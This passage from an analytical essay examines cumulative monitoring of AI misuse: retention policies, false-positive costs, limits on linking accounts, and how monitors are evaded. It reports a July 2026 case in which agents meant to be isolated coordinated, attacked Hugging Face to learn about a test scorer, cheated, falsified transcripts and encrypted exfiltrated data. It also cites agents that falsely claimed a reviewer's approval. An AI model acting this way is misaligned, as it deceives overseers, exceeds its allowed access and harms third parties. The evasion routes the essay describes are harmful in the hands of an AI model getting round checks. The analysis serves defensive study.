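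Anthropic at first required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) reports that Anthropic had predicted in its own risk report that customers would dislike this. In September, Anthropic dropped the requirement after companies complained that they couldn't use its best models with sensitive information. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) describes the intended replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a system that will eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with safeguards against misuse. The reversal shows that a provider may be unable to keep a monitoring rule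 that its customers can avoid by switching to a competitor.

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, still keeps a record of the customer's content, but stores it on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

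This preserves some cumulative monitoring without exposing the text to OpenAI's staff, but it weakens human review because OpenAI must decide how to respond to an alert without reading the conversation. An honest toxicologist may therefore have to hand over private data to resolve the alert. If the customer is the collector, the full alert goes to the person under suspicion. The announcement mentions coordination across accounts as a danger but does not explain how the system would compare records that belong to different customers.

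OpenAI's data guide also allows it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. OpenAI can then store their content in encrypted logs that staff read only if the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep the content its classifiers flag and let staff read it. The notice protects honest customers from a secret change in the terms, but a collector would receive the same notice and know that retention could begin.

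The stored evidence is itself dangerous. Four users may each have obtained only one of A, B, C and D, so none of them can produce the restricted result, but the provider's log contains all four. A monitor's working files would make the log more useful to a thief, since a list of routes shows which components belong together and a memory sorted by suspicion puts the most revealing material first. A laboratory can reduce the danger by storing the route list separately from the text, restricting access to both and deleting text it no longer needs, but deletion conflicts with the need to connect events months apart. Leaving each customer's record with the customer avoids one large store, but a research laboratory that monitors its own agents will still have all its fragments in one place.

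Monitoring records can compromise users' privacy even after names are removed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify its user even when an identifier reveals nothing. Activity logs may also contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, which would make it harder for two providers to find a campaign spread across both.

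### Researchers who resemble collectors

The false-positive rate per conversation understates a regular user's chance of being wrongly flagged over time. If the rate is 1.47% and errors are independent, someone who has 50 conversations in a year has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm, and someone who has 200 has a 95% chance. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent or evenly spread. They will be more common for a virologist than for someone writing a cookery book, and a false alarm that stays on a user's record can make later requests look more suspicious.

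Cumulative monitoring also tends to interrupt legitimate work late. A step-level rule might block step A at the start of a project, when the researcher can still choose another method. A cumulative rule allows A, B and C and then blocks D, perhaps after months of work. This affects fewer people, but each of them loses more. A laboratory could reduce the disruption by warning researchers when a project comes close to a listed route, although the warning would reveal part of the list.

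Wrongful blocking was already severe under simpler rules, as Anthropic found with Fable 5's biology classifiers. According to the instructions for the clustering monitor's second judge, its policy can block legitimate defensive security work and may cause harm through false positives. It is hard to tell how often providers correct such mistakes. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers disclose little about how they respond to violations, including whether they give reasons or allow appeals.

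Trusted access, as in Anthropic's limited-access programmes for models such as Mythos 5, is meant to distinguish the virologist from the collector using information that isn't in their requests. Suppose 1,000 harmless researchers and two collectors all hold D and E. If a programme verifies 900 of the researchers, reviewers have 102 unexplained cases instead of 1,002, and the share of collectors among them rises from 0.2% to about 2%.

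The remaining 100 researchers would probably include many students and independent scientists, who have no institution to vouch for them. Verification can also go out of date, since a verified person may change projects, lose control of an account or run an agent that exceeds its instructions. It would therefore be safer for the monitor to keep recording what verified users obtain and change only how it responds. For example, it could let a verified virologist have D and flag the case for later review, but withhold D from an unknown user until someone has checked.

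### What is missing

Most organisations could not run the monitors described so far, even if they were willing to. A report by Rao and colleagues draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It collects opinions about problems and does not measure how common each one is, but several of them would directly impede cumulative monitoring.

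One obstacle to cumulative monitoring is fragmented logging. When an agent works across several companies' systems, the record of its actions is split across different machines, and delays between them make it hard to reconstruct what every agent was doing at a given moment. Model developers often don't know how people use their models unless the company that built the application monitors this and tells them. Agent identifiers are not yet standardised, so a helper's session may have no reliable link to the agent that launched it.

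Workshop participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for what to monitor, no vetted list of tools and no clear plan for what to do after an alert. They struggled to hire people with the right expertise. According to one cited paper, human reviewers probably cannot keep up with live systems.

Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI, and Nguyen, of the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly argued in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the present scale, although regulators and safety experts assume that companies have it. Meanwhile, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy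 protections built in from the start.

Until that exists, they recommend that companies stop trying to log everything and monitor high-stakes uses most heavily. They cite network security, where engineers may record one packet in a thousand. Partial logging is sensible for failures visible in a single action, but it works badly for composition. If a laboratory logs a random half of its sessions, it has only a 1 in 16 chance of recording all four sessions in which an agent obtained A, B, C and D. If it logs one in a thousand, it will almost never record even two of them.

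Partnership on AI's criteria for where to monitor fit the problem better because they include what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memory across sessions, as well as the stakes of an action and whether anyone can reverse it. A request for A may have low stakes, but a research agent with lasting memory and a wide choice of tools would still qualify for close monitoring. A laboratory that can't log everything should therefore log some projects or agents completely instead of sampling sessions from all of them.

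### Compared with the alternatives

Supporters of monitoring can fairly object that its drawbacks should be weighed against those of the alternatives, which are to stop some of the research or leave it unwatched. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of the drawbacks of both.

After the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was about to deploy. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the allocation of graphics processors to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in the week after the restrictions, while the allocation to other work rose by 17.2%. Researchers evidently moved some of the freed computing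 to other projects, so the pause did not waste all of it.

A 20% overhead is smaller than a 59.2% drop, but the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does. Over a year it uses as much computing as about ten weeks of the monitored work, so a single two-week pause loses less computing. Monitoring has the advantage if the alternative is repeated pauses or a lasting ban on a line of research. Those are the realistic alternatives when the risk comes from the research itself rather than from a fault engineers can fix.

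The cost of unmonitored work is harder to estimate. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. That estimate excludes the delay to its research and the rebuilding of its security, which OpenAI says came at "great cost". Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools. If a company spends $100 million a year on the inference it monitors, a 20% overhead costs $20 million, more than the highest estimate for the investigation. Avoiding such investigations would justify the expense only if they happened more than once a year.

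The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on the harm it prevents. At half an hour per case and $100 an hour, reviewing the 2,200 false alarms for each campaign in the earlier example would cost about $110,000. That is little to spend to prevent an attack that would do $10 million of damage, but it is poor value if most of the campaigns would have failed anyway. The calculation leaves out the burden on researchers whose work is wrongly flagged, which they bear whether or not the campaign was serious.

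Labs may also have to slow down even with monitoring. In September, when OpenAI was already paying for the expanded monitoring, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

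## How monitoring fails or is evaded, and the replies

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages and pool their work. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the agents' activity three times before the attack, so better detection alone might not have prevented it.

### The Hugging Face incident

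The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be very persistent. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat.

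METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which would have made little sense to anyone following only one agent. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

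Agents had first left messages for one another in May, during earlier training runs. The warnings then came as follows:

| Date | What someone noticed | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were unaware of the board |
| June 27 | Suspicious scanning of the research network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced it to agents using a message board and advised that the test could continue |
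| July 5 | An outage, then signs of an administrator-level takeover | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal credentials | A security tool, then incident responders | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The on-call staff had identified the message board two weeks before the attack, which took place between July 11 and July 13, but they didn't think it justified stopping the test. The July 5 responders repaired a compromised server, which erased the board as a side effect, and agents created a new one on July 8. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that nobody yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for containment.

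Each group dealt with the part of the incident it could see. A network scan, a broken server and an agent leaving notes might each have an ordinary explanation, but together they were evidence that supposedly isolated agents were cooperating and taking control of OpenAI's systems. By July 5, the first observation was about 40 days old and belonged to a different team. No one was responsible for considering the warnings together, so OpenAI's incident response had the same weakness as step-level approval.

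*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives even earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible, and the company added no security measures.

California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In its own account, OpenAI already accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

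### What the replay suggested and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they didn't run on these tests. After the incident, the company applied its monitoring to the old records and concluded that the system it had deployed by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a separate model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

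These results are encouraging, but the monitors would probably do worse on an incident nobody had seen before, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. The June 27 alert came much earlier than the one in the replay, but it didn't stop the test.

OpenAI's change to the default response may therefore matter as much as the wider monitoring. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a severe alert in time. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The company is also specifying who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it, and building tools to halt every run of a test at once.

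The new monitoring covers all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is also defining triggers for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Under such a rule, the late-May observation should have reached the people who handled the July alert. OpenAI is training agents to report a broken task or stop safely, which could remove the reason many of them went to the board.

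The agents in July left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct most of what they did. A collector of ordinary-looking fragments might leave much less.

### Activity that cannot be linked to one actor

Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same credential for the service that hosted the message board. A log organised by credential would have shown many agents as one user. Public services more often have the opposite problem, where one actor appears as many users, so the monitor cannot connect a request for D to earlier requests for A, B and C.

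Suppose four accounts request one component each. The accounts might belong to four strangers or to a coalition that will combine the answers. If the wording and timing of the requests are identical, a monitor that reads only this traffic receives the same input in both cases. A deterministic monitor must therefore flag both cases or neither, and one that decides partly at random flags each case with the same probability.

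The monitor's recall on such coalitions therefore equals its false-positive rate on the matching strangers. A larger model or a longer memory can't change this. If one in 1,000 such groups is a coalition, only one in 1,000 alarms will be correct, which is no better than picking groups at random.

Real traffic will rarely match perfectly. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any pattern the monitor might react to. Then

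recall ≤ false-positive rate + δ.

If δ is 0.1 and the service can accept a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor can catch at most 11% of these coalitions. Even TwinGate, which learns to group requests by purpose, can succeed only to the extent that a collector's requests differ from everyone else's. This helps explain why every policy Sun and colleagues tested failed against collectors with unlinkable accounts.

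*PlanTwin* (2026) proves a related privacy result about an observer trying to tell whether two sessions concern the same object, when each session gives the object a new random label. If the details visible in both sessions have m equally likely combinations of values, seeing them can multiply the odds of a match by at most m. For example, a detail with four equally likely values can at most quadruple the odds. If no details are visible in both sessions, m is 1 and the observer learns nothing. A monitor trying to connect accounts is in the same position, so a payment card number is much more useful to it than a general topic.

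The best reply is to obtain information from outside the requests, such as verified identities, payment records or evidence of who receives the answers. The limit then no longer applies, because the monitor can tell the two cases apart. Anthropic used such information to connect many of the fraudulent accounts copying its models.

Language models can also find links that people left in their writing by accident. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that models can connect pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real people, and that the risk grows with every small personal detail someone posts. A provider could use similar methods to find coalitions, but doing so would also expose honest people who keep separate accounts for good reasons, such as a patient asking about an illness. Short technical requests may contain no personal details at all, so these methods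 could seriously harm privacy for little benefit.

Where no outside information is available, the provider can still require proof of identity for selected components. In the earlier example, one route needed A, B and C, and the other needed D and E. Suppose harmless users make the following requests each month:

| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 300 |

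Restricting C and E to verified users would close both routes to everyone else while affecting only 4% of requests (500 of 12,500). The provider wouldn't need to connect any accounts. But a verified user could still pass C to someone else, and any route missing from the list would remain open.

### Fragments diluted or spread over time

Even when a provider knows that one person sent every request, the relevant ones may be months apart or surrounded by harmless work. The monitor then still has the evidence, but it is too scattered to be noticeable. In July, OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which only 1,200 used the message board.

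Many monitors give old evidence less weight to limit false alarms. Suppose a monitor adds up suspicion scores that halve every 30 days and raises an alarm at 1.2. Four fragments that each score 0.4 would total 1.6 if they arrived together. If one arrived every 20 days, the total would reach only 0.91 and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

A better design would let suspicion fade but keep the record of what the actor obtained. A dataset obtained in March may still be usable in June, when an odd remark from March may mean little. Some components expire, such as a password that its owner has changed, so experts could give each component its own lifetime. Like Magnet's inventory, this design would keep mistaken marks and omit components the monitor failed to recognise.

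US banks have dealt with divided activity for decades. Under the rules that implement the Bank Secrecy Act, they must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions are by or for the same person, it must total the cash paid in on one business day and, separately, the cash taken out. If it knows that one person deposited $4,000 at each of three branches that day, it must report the $12,000 total.

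The same three deposits on three different days would not reach the daily limit. But federal law makes it a crime, called structuring, to divide transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is lawful. Banks must also report suspicious patterns involving smaller amounts, so a customer can't escape attention just by staying below $10,000.

AI companies could adopt both parts of this approach. They could treat an access coalition as one actor by adding up what all its accounts obtain. They could also make it a breach of their terms to divide a task to avoid a safeguard. They could then act on good evidence of deliberate splitting, without waiting for a complete set of components or proving that the actor could combine them.

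The comparison with banks has limits. Dollars are interchangeable, so a bank only has to add up amounts, whereas a monitor has to recognise which components belong together. Banks also verify their customers' identities, which many AI services don't.

Proving why someone divided a task may be harder still, because people naturally break large projects into smaller questions. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that defendants knew it was illegal to split cash transactions to avoid a bank's report to the government. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report. The tax authority later seized money from small businesses with lawful incomes because they had repeatedly deposited amounts below the reporting limit. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An AI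 company with a similar rule should expect to accuse some innocent users and would need a workable appeals process.

### Work outside the watched systems

A monitor provides no evidence about work it doesn't cover. Incomplete coverage was OpenAI's main problem in July, since it already had monitors that could have read the agents' reasoning. METR's October review estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring (reported in Constantin 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

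Within one company, the most reliable remedy is to make monitoring a condition of running an agent. If a job can reach its tools only through a monitored gateway, it stops when the monitor is missing instead of running unobserved. The company also has to check for ways for agents to bypass the gateway. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a shared service that did.

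No company can impose such a condition on its competitors. If an actor gets A and B from one provider and C from another, each provider has an incomplete record of what the actor has obtained. They could fill the gaps only by sharing information.

The investigation of the July attack shows how useful a small amount of sharing can be. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Within a day, these exact matches connected two investigations that had begun separately.

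OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in contact since July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. But OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents, so it had asked only as a customer whether the attack affected its data. The companies couldn't compare evidence until both had found something suspicious, which might never happen if the activity is split into fragments too small to attract attention.

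Providers could routinely compare scrambled versions of payment details or other identifiers. If the same payment card appeared beside A and B at one company and C at another, the two companies could investigate together. This would reveal less than exchanging conversations but would still disclose that a person uses both services. The scrambling would also need careful design, since a company with a list of likely card numbers could scramble them all and look for matches.

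Sharing alarms can multiply mistakes. Suppose five providers each wrongly flag 1% of their users, the errors are independent, and everyone uses all five. If each provider blocks anyone flagged by any of the others, about 4.9% of innocent users lose access everywhere. Requiring flags from two providers reduces this to about 0.1%, but would miss a collector whose activity looked suspicious to only one of them. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because a toxicologist is likely to look suspicious to several providers for the same reason.

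Banking again offers a precedent. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act legally protects financial institutions that share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and institutions must notify the US Treasury first. A similar arrangement for AI companies could define what information they may exchange and for what purpose, and prevent them from using it for commercial advantage. It should also ensure that a company investigates before acting on another company's warning.

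Sharing between providers won't reveal work done with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. No company receives the requests, so there may be no log to share. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the capabilities of the models in the July attack. An open-weight model can also do the planning and combine the results while a stronger commercial model does only the difficult parts. The test attack that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built worked roughly this way.

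A monitor can allow for this by assuming that everyone already has whatever open-weight models can provide. If H is the set of components recorded for an actor and O is the set available from open-weight models, the monitor should calculate the distance from

H ∪ O,

which means everything in either set. Suppose O contains A, B and D. Every user is then one component away from the restricted result, because C would complete one route and E the other. The monitor gains nothing from remembering who obtained A, B or D. Controlling C and E one request at a time would work just as well.

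Cumulative monitoring will therefore become less useful as open-weight models supply more of the components. Once they can supply every component, monitoring by commercial providers can no longer prevent the result. Controls on physical steps, such as the checks some companies make before selling synthetic DNA, may remain effective. If the result is entirely software, defenders may have to focus on limiting the damage.

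### Disguised content

A monitor may see everything an actor does and still misunderstand it. The text may state a false purpose, as the reworded requests in CSTM-Bench did. It may also make a component look like something else, or be unreadable. During the July attack, an agent encrypted a private archive before moving it to a public site, so no one could have known what it contained from the uploaded file alone.

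Harmful work can also consist of ordinary operations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* points out that its method looks like a series of harmless summarising, searching and ranking tasks. The researchers are pessimistic that model providers could detect and block this use. A monitor would have to detect that the combined output identified a person who had tried to remain anonymous. Flagging summaries would not solve the problem, because almost everyone asks for them.

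The best reply is to examine what the work does rather than the actor's description of it. A reviewer can run a program in a closed environment, check where data is going, and read a file in the agent's workspace before the agent encrypts it. In a high-risk project, an unreadable output could be enough reason to pause work until someone explains it. This rule needs exceptions because laboratories routinely encrypt medical records and other confidential data.

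The monitor may also be able to read AI agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found agents openly discussing how they might deceive the scorer. The agents tried to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning, and the investigators suggest this may explain why the agents didn't seem to expect the scorer to read it.

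Models' written reasoning may not remain a useful source of evidence, because models that come to expect someone to read it may write less openly. It also offers little protection against a person who collects outputs from several agents, since that person can keep the plan private and give each agent an honest explanation of a harmless-looking part. The monitor then has to recognise what the outputs make possible, which is especially difficult for a component that experts have never described.

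### Falsified records

All the monitors discussed so far depend on a reasonably accurate record. If an agent obtains A but the log shows a harmless command, the inventory will contain a zero instead of a one. Later checks will repeat the mistake, however carefully they combine the evidence.

This happened on a small scale in July. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 (about 7%) in which the agent had made it look as though it had run a different command or received a different result. All the examples they found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators, and they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

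The true number is probably somewhat higher. The investigators relied on AI systems to search the transcripts, and those systems missed some known cases, including tampering by the agent that had started the main message board. More sophisticated falsification would also have been harder to find.

OpenAI's report is more reassuring. The company found no case in which attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This appears to conflict with the altered transcripts that Wijk and colleagues found, but the two groups may have examined different evidence, since OpenAI makes the statement while discussing its review of training runs. A laboratory should still plan for agents that can alter transcripts, because the outside investigators found examples in records of the incident itself.

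A second record that the agent can't change protects better than a more careful search of one transcript. Network equipment can record where data went, and a storage system can record which files changed. If the network log shows an outgoing connection that is missing from the agent's transcript, that is a reason to investigate. Records held by another organisation are especially useful. For example, Hugging Face's evidence helped confirm what OpenAI's agents had done without relying on the agents' transcripts.

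The second record has to be independent of the first. If the same administrator account controls both logs, an agent that takes over the account can alter both. This is a realistic concern because the July agents obtained administrator access to several systems. A network log may also record only that a connection took place, not what passed through it.

Agents can also undermine oversight in more ordinary ways. Researchers at Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, looked for monitor evasion in real programming work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) defines this as an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. Examples include adding code to the main version of a project without authorisation and falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria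 and counted a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset, or about 95 sessions. In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate rounded to 0.0%, which means one case at most. The study can't show how much of this gap comes from the models, the users or the kinds of work. The researchers tried particularly hard to avoid false positives for severe evasion, so the judge may have missed some real cases.

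These figures suggest that a laboratory shouldn't accept an agent's own report that someone approved its work. To catch a false claim of approval, the monitor would have to check the reviewer's record. At the rate in the public dataset, 10,000 sessions would include about 190 severe cases. The figures don't measure how often agents evade cumulative monitors or pursue restricted results.
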